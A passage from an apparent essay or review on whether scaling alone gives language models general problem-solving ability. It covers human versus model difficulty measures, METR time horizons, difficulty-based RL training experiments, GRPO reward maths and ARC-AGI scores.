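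Their data support a narrower conclusion, because most of these measures do not record how well people did. A question's grade level shows when pupils usually study the topic, but not how many get the question wrong. The length of the correct option in a multiple-choice exam has little to do with how hard it is to choose. The experts' ratings of ARC questions come closer to measuring difficulty for people, but they have only three levels and also correlated weakly with difficulty for models.

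More direct measures of human difficulty still give only modest correlations. *RIDE* (2025) compared language models' average accuracy on mathematics problems with difficulty ratings from Art of Problem Solving, a community for competition mathematics. The correlation was −0.52, meaning that accuracy tended to be lower on problems that people rated as harder.

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used real students' results on four sets of questions, taken from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests and the two parts of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. More than 300 medical students had answered each medical question. Li and colleagues gave the questions to 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, and used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for those models.

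| Exam | Correlation of student and model difficulty | Share of all questions that about 90% of models solved | Same share among the hardest third for students | Share of the easiest third for students that most models failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
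| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

For almost every question that students found easy, at least half of the models answered correctly. A question in these exams that is easy for people is therefore probably easy for models too, but one that is hard for people may or may not be hard for models. On the medical exam, nearly all the models solved 70% of the questions that students found hardest, compared with 76% for the whole exam, so the students' results were almost no help in predicting which questions the models would find hard. They were more useful in SAT mathematics, where the share fell from 55% for the whole exam to 32% for the questions that students found hardest.

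One likely reason for the difference is that medical questions depend heavily on remembering facts, which models pick up from far more text than any student reads. The medical exam was also too easy for these models. Nearly all of them solved three quarters of the questions, which left little variation to compare with the students' results.

The four exams contain almost no easy questions that models get wrong. This does not refute Moravec's paradox, because the paradox concerns abilities such as seeing and moving, and the exams all consist of written questions.

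Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, had already found that problems easy for people also tend to be easy for models. But scaling and fine-tuning did not produce a range of easy problems that users could count on the models to solve without mistakes. This is compatible with the results of Li and colleagues, because one model can get an easy question wrong that most of the others answer correctly. Users therefore can't assume that a model that has just solved a hard problem will get an easy one right.

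People and models sometimes seem to fail for the same reason. People do worse on logic problems that are abstract or contradict their beliefs, and *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports the same pattern in models. The models' confidence was also related to how long people took to respond. But on the Wason task, a more complex logic puzzle, people and models made different kinds of errors.

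### A model can encode human difficulty without sharing it

A month before Kordi and colleagues published their results, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) reported a finding that seems to contradict them. Lugoloobi and Russell gave 60 models problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), a set of contests for school students. The difficulty of each problem had already been estimated from the students' results using item response theory. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers its layers calculate, after it had read the problem but before it wrote an answer. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict how hard students had found the problem.

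On problems not used to fit the probes, the best probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with how difficult the problems were for students. For problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, the best correlation was 0.81. On GSM8K, where the difficulty labels came from other language models' results, it was only 0.58.

Both findings can be true because Kordi and colleagues compared human measures of difficulty with models' failures, whereas Lugoloobi and Russell compared such measures with information inside a model. A mathematics teacher can often tell which questions a class will get wrong and still answer all of them correctly. Similarly, a model's activations can contain information about which problems students find hard, even if the model has no trouble with those problems.

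Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* by measuring human and model difficulty on the same AMC problems. The earlier comparison was weaker because it used different problems for each. They ran one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, at three levels of reasoning effort, with longer chains of thought at the higher levels.

| Model | Correlation for students' difficulty | Correlation for the model's own success rate |
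|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.40 |

The probes predicted students' results better than the model's own results, and the gap widened as the model reasoned for longer. Part of the decline from 0.58 to 0.40 may come from how success was measured. GPT-OSS-20B made only five attempts per problem, so its success rate on each problem could take only six values. Success rates also vary little when a model solves nearly every problem, which leaves little for the probes to predict.

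The correlation between how hard students found the problems and how hard a probe predicted the model would find them also fell, from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort. At every effort level, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the students' difficulty did. Yet the model wrote its longest answers to the problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them easily.

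Much of the information about human difficulty is in the wording of the problem. A simple statistical method based only on which words a problem contains reached a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 with difficulty for students, compared with only 0.15 for question length. But the probes probably pick up more than vocabulary. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, translated the AMC problems into 20 other languages and tested four models. Probes fitted in one language still reached an average correlation of 0.76 to 0.78 in another. The probes may be detecting the topic, since some topics are harder for students than others.

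Asking models directly how hard students would find a question works much less well. Li and colleagues showed their 21 models the exam questions with the correct answers, and the models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the students' results. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, ahead of the newer GPT-5 at 0.34. The ratings were almost useless for predicting the models' own mistakes. A typical model rated a question it had got wrong as harder than one it had got right only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

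### How long a task takes people

Human measures of difficulty predict which tasks models find hard much better when the tasks range from trivial to very long. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, measures difficulty by the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, most of them in software, that took people between about a second and 30 hours. Picking out which of four files is a shell script, for example, took three seconds. METR timed professionals with relevant experience on most of the tasks, and the researchers estimated the times for 21 others. Each model then attempted each task about eight times.

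The logarithm of the time humans took explained about 80% of the variation in the models' average success. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9, far higher than Kordi and colleagues found for any of their measures.

Kwa and colleagues adapted the Rasch formula to calculate a time horizon for each model:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. The logarithm of h replaces ability and the logarithm of t replaces difficulty, while β now sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR measures difficulty by timing people, so it can do this before any model tries the task, whereas the ordinary Rasch model estimates difficulty from the solvers' own results.

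Kwa and colleagues found that models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks four to six times shorter than their 50% horizon. If a model's 50% horizon is one hour and the factor is five, the middle of that range, the formula gives a success rate of 80% on tasks that take people 12 minutes, 50% on one-hour tasks and 20% on five-hour tasks.

The overall fit is strong in large part because the longest task took people about 100,000 times as long as the shortest. Even a crude measure will put most pairs of tasks in the right order over such a range. Ranking tasks of similar length is much harder. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed a later version of METR's data, with 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from the models' results, then compared it with how long the task took people.

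Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were barely harder for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian also note that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used times supplied by experts instead.

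Human time also depends on who does the task. When METR tested models on problems from its own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. This makes sense, since a model, like a contractor, starts without knowing the project. Human times are therefore useful for predicting a model's success only if they come from people about as familiar with the work as the model is.

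Some tasks do not fit the pattern at all. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that AI systems struggle with some simple spatial puzzles that people solve quickly, and quickly do other tasks that would take people an extremely long time. Kwa and colleagues also found that tasks with the same human time varied widely in difficulty for models. They explained some of this variation by scoring the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task was novel or the situation changed while the model was working. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. A person can judge such factors from a task description, so they can be used along with human time to predict difficulty in advance.

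The strongest models are now too capable for METR's current tasks to measure reliably. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The data therefore can't establish whether human completion time still predicts model failure on projects that take people weeks or months.

### Rating what a task demands

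Measuring difficulty by how long a task takes people gives a single number, but two tasks that each take an hour may be hard for different reasons. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) presents a way to rate these reasons separately. According to *Scales++* (2025), which builds on this work, the original method uses 18 written rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding what other people think. The language model GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on each demand.

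A physics problem might score 4 for quantitative reasoning, 3 for knowledge of natural science and 0 for understanding other people. A model's results on many rated questions show how well it handles each level of each demand. Researchers can use this ability profile and a new question's ratings to predict whether the model will solve it.

This kind of prediction weakens the strongest version of the counterargument, because the question is rated before the model attempts it. It also gives critics of scaling some support. If a model fails mostly on questions that demand spatial reasoning, for example, developers have a specific difficulty to work on. But to predict failure, researchers first need the model's results on many other questions, and the predictions can only reflect demands that the rubrics cover and that GPT-4o rates sensibly.

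### Newer models and new kinds of task

A difficulty ranking based on one group of models can hold for another. Kordi and colleagues tested their rankings on the Qwen3 family, which they had not used to calculate the rankings. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest tenth of each dataset to the hardest. A developer with results from older models can therefore reasonably guess which problems of the same kind will be hard for a new model. Kordi and colleagues warned, however, that changes in models' abilities could change how hard each problem is.

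How hard people find a problem may become a worse guide to how hard models find it as models improve. In experiments by Lugoloobi and colleagues, a model's difficulties matched students' difficulties less closely when it reasoned for longer about the same problems. There are also very few failures to predict on ordinary exams. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5 answered 97.6% of the SAT reading and writing questions correctly, missing only about 32 of 1,338.

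Predicting results on new kinds of task is a harder test than predicting them for new models. Nguyen and Fithian checked their predictions by repeatedly leaving out a fifth of METR's data, so the tasks they predicted came from the same collection. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a probe fitted on mathematics would also work on programming. Kwa and colleagues found evidence that time horizons can differ by a large factor between fields, so a horizon measured on software tasks may be far too long or too short for legal work, for example.

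METR has tried to extend its method to other fields by estimating human times under various assumptions. *BRIDGE* (2026) argues that these assumptions become more fragile as benchmarks grow more varied and open-ended. It proposes instead to estimate each task's difficulty from models' results and convert that into an expected human time. This avoids timing people on every new benchmark, but it can't identify hard tasks before any model has tried them.

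For a task unlike any in these collections, a forecaster has no earlier failures to learn from and does not know how quickly the success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The counterargument is strongest for such tasks, and the claim that scaling will produce general problem-solving ability is a prediction about them.

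## Training experiments that vary the difficulty of the problems

If critics of scaling are right that somebody has to work on what makes tasks difficult, a model trained on problems chosen by difficulty should gain abilities that it wouldn't gain from the same training on problems chosen without regard to difficulty. Researchers can test this directly by training copies of one model on problems of different difficulty, keeping the rest of the training the same, and comparing what the copies can solve.

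### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

Easy problems are plentiful, and their answers are easy to check. If training on them were enough to make a model solve hard problems, developers would not need to look for hard ones. Early results were encouraging. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave pretrained language models easy questions with answers, either as examples in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, and tested them on hard questions. They used six human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, and one based on a model's loss. The models often did as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. The researchers concluded that collecting easy data can be better even if hard questions matter most, because hard data cost more and contain more errors.

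However, the models may already have been able to answer the hard questions before they saw the easy ones. The easy examples may mainly have shown them what kind of answer the researchers wanted, as seems to have happened with GPT-3's translations. In that case, the difficulty of the examples would hardly matter.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) relied on the idea that the ability to judge solutions may carry over to harder problems better than the ability to produce them. They trained an evaluator, a model that scores solutions, on easy tasks and then used it on harder ones, either to pick the best of several attempts or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. According to Kordi and colleagues, Sun and colleagues found that evaluators could carry over to harder problems even where models fine-tuned on easy data did not. Such evaluators would remove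 the need for people to supply answers to hard problems.

Kordi and colleagues measured transfer in more detail. They used the difficulty rankings they had calculated from thousands of models' answers to split each of six datasets into ten bins of equal size, then fine-tuned a model on the answers from one bin and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this for every bin and for seven models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

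Transfer was best between neighbouring difficulty bins and weakened with distance. On MMLU-Pro, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest tenth did well on other easy questions, but its performance dropped quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range. After training on the hardest questions in BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, the same model did worse on easy questions than before fine-tuning. On GSM8K, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer and the Llama models hardly any.

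These results probably differ from the earlier ones partly because the studies define "hard" differently. Many questions that people consider hard are easy for models, so a model can do well on a set of them without having learned to solve anything that is hard for models. Kordi and colleagues also used ten levels of difficulty, rather than the two or three in earlier studies, so they could test much larger gaps in difficulty.

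Their experiment is a limited test of what training can teach. A tenth of the GSM8K questions they used is only about 130 problems, which is very little practice. Fine-tuning can also lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to difficulty. When Kordi and colleagues trained on the solutions supplied with the MATH dataset, every model got worse, so they replaced many of them with solutions that models had written. Scores below the starting point are therefore weak evidence that the gap in difficulty caused the decline. The steady weakening of transfer as that gap grew is harder to explain away, and it appeared in models of every size they tested. The larger models scored higher overall, but the choice of training problems still affected their scores.

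Kordi and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so the effect of difficulty could be quite different. They cite a 2025 study by Pikus and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on the hardest examples gave better results than training on all the examples.

### A controlled experiment with reinforcement learning

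Nobody knows exactly what a model has learned from web text, so it is hard to tell whether later training created an ability or brought out an existing one. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by training small models from scratch on word problems generated by a program. One problem describes the numbers of different kinds of schools in three towns, often in terms of each other, and asks for a missing number. A problem's difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations in its solution. The program can also turn the same calculation into a story about zoo animals or a film festival.

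Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems and worked solutions with 2 to 10 operations. Its pass@128 was nearly perfect on new problems in that range, above zero for 11 to 14 operations, and close to zero for 15 to 20. An attempt counted as correct only if the final answer and every necessary step were right, so the model could not score by guessing.

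They then trained copies of this model with reinforcement learning, using about 200,000 problems from a different range for each copy.

| Operations in the training problems | Relation to pretraining | Reward as training continued |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 | Already covered | Levelled off |
| 9 to 12 | Partly beyond it | Rose significantly |
| 11 to 14 | Just beyond it | Rose significantly |
| 17 to 20 | Far beyond it | Levelled off |

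On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved the model's first attempt but never pass@128, which had little room to rise. On longer problems, results depended heavily on the choice of training problems. Training on 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, longer than any the model had practised. Zhang and colleagues describe well-chosen problems as lying at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. The largest gain from training on such problems was 42 percentage points.

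This is the clearest evidence that choosing problems by difficulty can produce a new ability, because the copies had the same pretraining, training method and number of practice problems. The copy that trained on the hardest problems, those with 17 to 20 operations, made little progress, so harder problems were not always better.

However, Zhang and colleagues compared four choices of training problems only with each other. The natural way to test scaling alone would be to train a copy of the model on an even mix of problems with 2 to 20 operations. About a fifth of those problems would have 11 to 14 operations, so the model might reach the same ability with roughly five times as many problems. If it did, choosing problems would save computing power but would not be necessary for the ability.

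The experiment also used only one size of model, so we can't tell whether a larger model would have solved the longest problems after the same pretraining, as a defender of the pretraining-only claim would expect. The problems also varied in difficulty in an unusually simple way. Longer problems required more of the same arithmetic, and the researchers knew how difficult each one was because they had generated it. Many hard problems in mathematics or science require an idea that the solver has never used, and a developer can't identify the ones just beyond a model's range by counting operations.

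### What earlier training has to supply

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the pretraining data to zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, plus a small share of school problems with only two operations. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on equal numbers of zoo and school problems, both with 2 to 20 operations.

The model did not learn to solve the longer school problems when school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1%, it learned to solve school problems with up to 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points. The model apparently needed some familiarity with the school setting before it could apply what it had learned from long zoo problems.

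This favours scaling in two ways. Pretraining on the internet supplies simple examples from a huge number of subjects, and reinforcement learning may be able to build on them. The training problems in this experiment also ranged from very easy to very hard, so the model acquired the ability without anyone selecting problems at the edge of its competence. The short school problems probably provided the first rewards.

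The 1% figure should not be applied to real models, since very few subjects make up 1% of the text on the internet. Zhang and colleagues varied the share while keeping the total amount of data fixed, so their results do not show whether the model needed 1% of the data or the number of tokens this represented, about 100 million. If it needed that many tokens, a larger collection of text would eventually contain enough of a rare subject. If it needed that share, developers would have to add material on the subject deliberately, because collecting more text with the same proportions would not help.

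The experiments also varied the share of pretraining problems near the top of the range of 2 to 10 operations. A larger share led to better results both before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added the most when these problems made up about 20% of the data, raising pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. It added less at smaller shares because the model had learned too little in pretraining, and at larger shares because pretraining had already produced much of the improvement.

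Mid-training can provide the same kind of preparation later. Zhang and colleagues continued to train the model to predict text, now mostly on problems with 11 to 14 operations and their solutions, before starting reinforcement learning. With the same total computing power, this combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. But when they used more computing power, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on these problems. Worked solutions may therefore be most useful when computing power is limited, although both methods used problems chosen for their difficulty.

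Mid-training can help without such a choice. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) used GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They prompted a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to solve each problem in up to 64 ways, based on the mathematician George Pólya's advice on problem-solving, such as working backwards or dividing a problem into parts. They then trained the model on its correct solutions before reinforcement learning.

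Compared with reinforcement learning alone, this raised pass@64 by 2.26 to 6.55 points on six harder sets of mathematics problems. The largest gain was on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, where 6.55 points is about two of the 30 problems. The gains are modest, but they show that a model can get better at hard problems by learning more ways to solve easy ones.

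### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make existing ones reliable?

Zhang and colleagues designed their experiment partly to explain an influential negative result. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models solved more problems when given one or a few attempts at each, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics questions, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

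A model can become more accurate and still solve fewer problems. Suppose it solves one problem in 30% of its attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. Its average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. Before training, the model had about a 92% chance of solving the second problem at least once in 128 attempts, so its average pass@128 falls from about 96% to 50%.

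Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on the 25 hardest GSM8K questions it had answered correctly, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. The pattern was similar in programming, where a program can hardly pass a set of tests by luck. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce. But a model distilled from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on that model's solutions, solved more problems than its original version at every number of attempts they tried.

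If this conclusion held generally, pretraining and distillation would determine which problems a model can solve, and further practice would only make it more reliable. Zhang and colleagues argue that the conclusion applies to problems that pretraining already covers well. The main models that Yue and colleagues tested had practised on GSM8K and the MATH training set, which contain kinds of problems that are common in pretraining data. In the controlled experiment, practice on familiar problems also improved first-attempt accuracy but not pass@128.

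This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Yue and colleagues also trained a model themselves on 2,000 competition problems. On those problems, its success rate on one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell. The low starting rate left plenty of room for improvement, so the set as a whole was not too easy. But the problems must have varied in difficulty, and Yue and colleagues did not select those at the edge of the model's ability. Their experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can reduce the range of problems a model can solve, but it does not test the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose.

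A model's users may also care more about reliability than about pass@256. A correct proof that appears once in 256 attempts is useful if a program can identify it, but almost useless if a person has to read all 256.

### Why the success rate affects learning

Much of the effect of difficulty follows from how the training calculates rewards. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes several attempts at each problem and compares them with each other. If attempt i receives a reward rᵢ of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its advantage is

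Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ. In practice, developers add a tiny constant to s to avoid dividing by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If one of eight attempts is correct, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct attempt has an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one has about −0.38. Training then strongly reinforces the rare success. But if all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing about the problem from the rewards, however much computing power the attempts used.

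For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance that a group of G independent attempts contains both successes and failures is

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

| Success rate on one attempt | Useful groups with 8 attempts | Useful groups with 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 57% | 97% |
| 1% | 8% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% |

The figures are the same for very easy problems, so a 99% success rate is as uninformative as a 1% rate. This helps explain why the training reward levelled off both for problems the small models could already solve and for problems far too hard for them.

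A lack of useful groups, meaning those with both correct and incorrect answers, may also help explain why training narrowed what the models could solve. With eight attempts per problem, a problem the model solves 50% of the time produces a useful group about 13 times as often as one it solves 1% of the time. Most updates therefore improve solutions the model already finds fairly often, and could make its rare solutions to other problems even rarer. When Yue and colleagues increased the number of attempts from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, as this explanation predicts. But the original model still overtook the trained one, so the lack of useful groups is unlikely to be the whole cause.

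More computing power helps as long as the success rate is not too low, because a developer can run more attempts. Once the model receives a few rewards, its success rate rises and later groups of attempts become more useful. At a success rate of one in a million, the model needs about a million attempts on average to produce its first correct solution. If the rate falls exponentially with the length of the solution, as it does for the chains of small parity problems, the number of attempts needed soon exceeds what a developer can run.

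### When a model knows every step but never combines them

A model can fail at nearly every attempt to solve a problem even if it can carry out every step of the solution. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested this with two simple operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, starting again from zero after nine. Applying both in that order turns 41957 into 19574 and then into 49574. Each test problem required two to four operations and used both kinds.

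Qu fine-tuned three small language models until they carried out each operation almost perfectly in isolation. None solved any of 150 test problems that combined the operations, even with 64 attempts per problem. Qu then gave each model the same reinforcement learning, either immediately or after showing it 100 examples of combined operations. The table gives success rates on a single attempt.

| Model | No combined examples: before → after reinforcement learning | 100 combined examples: before → after reinforcement learning |
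|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% |

For the two Qwen models, a small amount of targeted data determined whether reinforcement learning worked at all. Qu knew which part of the task was missing and supplied examples of just that part, which is the kind of work critics of scaling mean when they talk about working on what makes a task difficult. The result is also evidence against a simple version of the argument that models will solve hard problems once they have learned all the necessary skills.

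Gemma improved without this help. Qu examined its training records and found that, before reinforcement learning began, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each. That could mean as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts, but they were apparently enough to get learning started. The Qwen models might also have improved with many more attempts, although Qu's experiment does not show how many they would have needed.

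Qu proposes to predict the effect of reinforcement learning from how often a model produces complete solutions and how well it performs the separate steps. So far, the evidence mainly supports the first measurement. Some models had learned only the operation that moves a digit before they saw 300 combined examples. They almost always failed when asked to add three to the first digit on its own, yet reinforcement learning raised their success on combined problems to between 17% and 40%. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that testing the separate steps improves the prediction.

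### Choosing problems by measured success rate

These experiments suggest that even if nobody can tell in advance which tasks will be hard for a machine, developers can measure difficulty by letting the model attempt each problem many times and recording how often it succeeds. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that a model fails on the first attempt but solves within k attempts. As the model improves, developers can measure again, and some problems that were too hard before will have moved into this range. This method needs no human ratings of difficulty, which are often a poor guide to what is hard for models.

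Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, built a training method on this idea. They sorted mathematics problems by how many attempts, up to 256, a model needed to solve each one. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's solutions to ten problems it rarely solved and ten it had not solved. They then used reinforcement learning on a range of problems chosen to suit its current ability, and sorted the problems again.

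Across five models and three sets of test problems, the new method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the original models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points, which agrees with the findings of Yue and colleagues. Of the 538 cases in which an original model had failed all 256 attempts at a problem, the new method solved 226. It left 350 cases unsolved in total, including 38 that the original models had solved.

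This is promising, but it does not isolate the effect of choosing problems by difficulty, because the method also adds solutions from a teacher model. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, distillation had already widened the range of problems models could solve. Sorting the problems also takes computing power. Cai and colleagues made up to 256 attempts at each problem, three times over. The maximum of 768 attempts would be enough for 96 groups of eight in ordinary training.

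Some of the original scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, solved only 15.2% of one set of problems on the first attempt, while the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 49.8%. The test may have cut off long answers or failed to parse their format. If so, part of the improvement could come from models learning to finish their answers in the expected form.

Measured success rates have a more basic limit. Suppose a model fails 128 times in a row and its attempts are independent. The highest success rate that is still compatible with this at the usual 95% confidence level satisfies

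(1 − p)¹²⁸ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 2.3%

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time would fail all of 128 attempts about 28% of the time. The result would look the same if the success rate were one in a million or exactly zero. Doubling the attempts to 256 only lowers the upper bound on the success rate to about 1.2%, and showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts, all of them failures. Qu makes the same point about finite sampling, and Gemma's unexpected progress illustrates it.

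Success rates therefore work well for ranking problems that a model sometimes solves, but they cannot rank the ones it never solves. If a model fails all 128 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, the developer cannot tell from those failures which problems need a little more training and which need a new idea. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 had a similar limit, because it left out problems that smaller models had never solved. The method also requires a reliable way to check each answer, so it does not extend easily to problems such as choosing a good research question.

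### Whether automatic selection counts as targeted work

A program that keeps every problem with a success rate between 1% and 50% does not use any knowledge of what makes those problems hard, whereas targeted work starts from that knowledge. The same program would work for algebra, computer code or chemistry, as long as another program could check the answers. More computing power also makes its measurements of success rates more accurate. Automatic selection therefore fits the general-method reading of "scaling alone" and Sutton's preference for methods that make use of computation, but not the pretraining-only reading, which excludes reinforcement learning.

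However, developers can only select from the problems they have already collected. If a collection contains simple exercises and unsolved research questions but nothing in between, no problem will have a success rate in the useful range. Developers then have to add problems of intermediate difficulty, which is one reason companies build special training environments. To do this well, they may need to know what makes the research questions hard. A program like the one Zhang and colleagues used can automatically generate problems at every level, but somebody first has to find a measure of difficulty for it to use.

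The methods for helping models with problems they never solve also differ in how targeted they are. Qu's 100 examples targeted one known gap. Cai and colleagues' procedure could work in many subjects, but it needs a stronger model as a teacher, which the developers of the strongest model don't have. RRV and colleagues used no teacher but relied on Pólya's advice, which is human knowledge about solving problems in general.

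The remaining option is to make more attempts until one succeeds. This is scaling alone in a strict sense, and the results with Gemma show that it can work even when the success rate is very small. For a problem with no measured successes, nobody can predict whether a success will take another thousand attempts or more than any computer could make.

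## What the record of released systems shows

Released systems are far more capable than the small models in controlled experiments, and their scores on public tests have risen quickly since late 2024. Scores alone do not show what caused the improvement. A gain may come from more parameters, data or computing power, from a new method that helps with many tasks, or from work on the kind of task in the test. Developers rarely publish enough about their training to tell these explanations apart, so the most informative tests are those designed to rule out one of them.

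### A test meant to resist larger models

The AI researcher François Chollet published such a test, now called ARC-AGI, in 2019. Each puzzle usually shows three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one typical puzzle, the first grid contains green lines, some of which form closed loops. The second grid is the same except that the cells inside the loops are yellow. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the original version.

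ARC-AGI is based on Chollet's definition of a general system as one that efficiently acquires new skills and solves problems that nobody designed or trained it for (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). A model can do well on an ordinary exam without this ability if its training data contain enough similar questions. Every ARC-AGI puzzle therefore follows a different rule, and the puzzles used for official scores are secret. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge, only ideas that young children have, such as objects, simple shapes and small numbers. If scaling up pretraining mainly gives a model more patterns to recall, it should help very little on these puzzles.

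The test is also a fair challenge to Gwern's version of the scaling hypothesis. Gwern argued that a large enough model would acquire a general procedure for learning new tasks from a few examples, and these puzzles require that ability.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the test, has taken a side in this dispute, stating on its website that "scaling alone will not produce general intelligence". This is more reason to question its explanations than its scores, because it runs official tests on hidden puzzles under a published policy.

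| Version | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
| 1 | GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% |
| 1 | o3 (preview) | December 2024 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with more inference compute |
| 2 | o3 | May 2025 | 3% |
| 2 | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 52.9% |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 92.5% |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| 3 | GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
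| 3 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model |

### Why version 1 fell

Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000, according to the *ARC-AGI-2* paper. Kaplan and colleagues' formula implies that this much extra computing power would lower the loss by about 37%. Yet the best ARC-AGI score from any system was only about 34%. Most of the leading entries in those years were programs that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations, not large language models.

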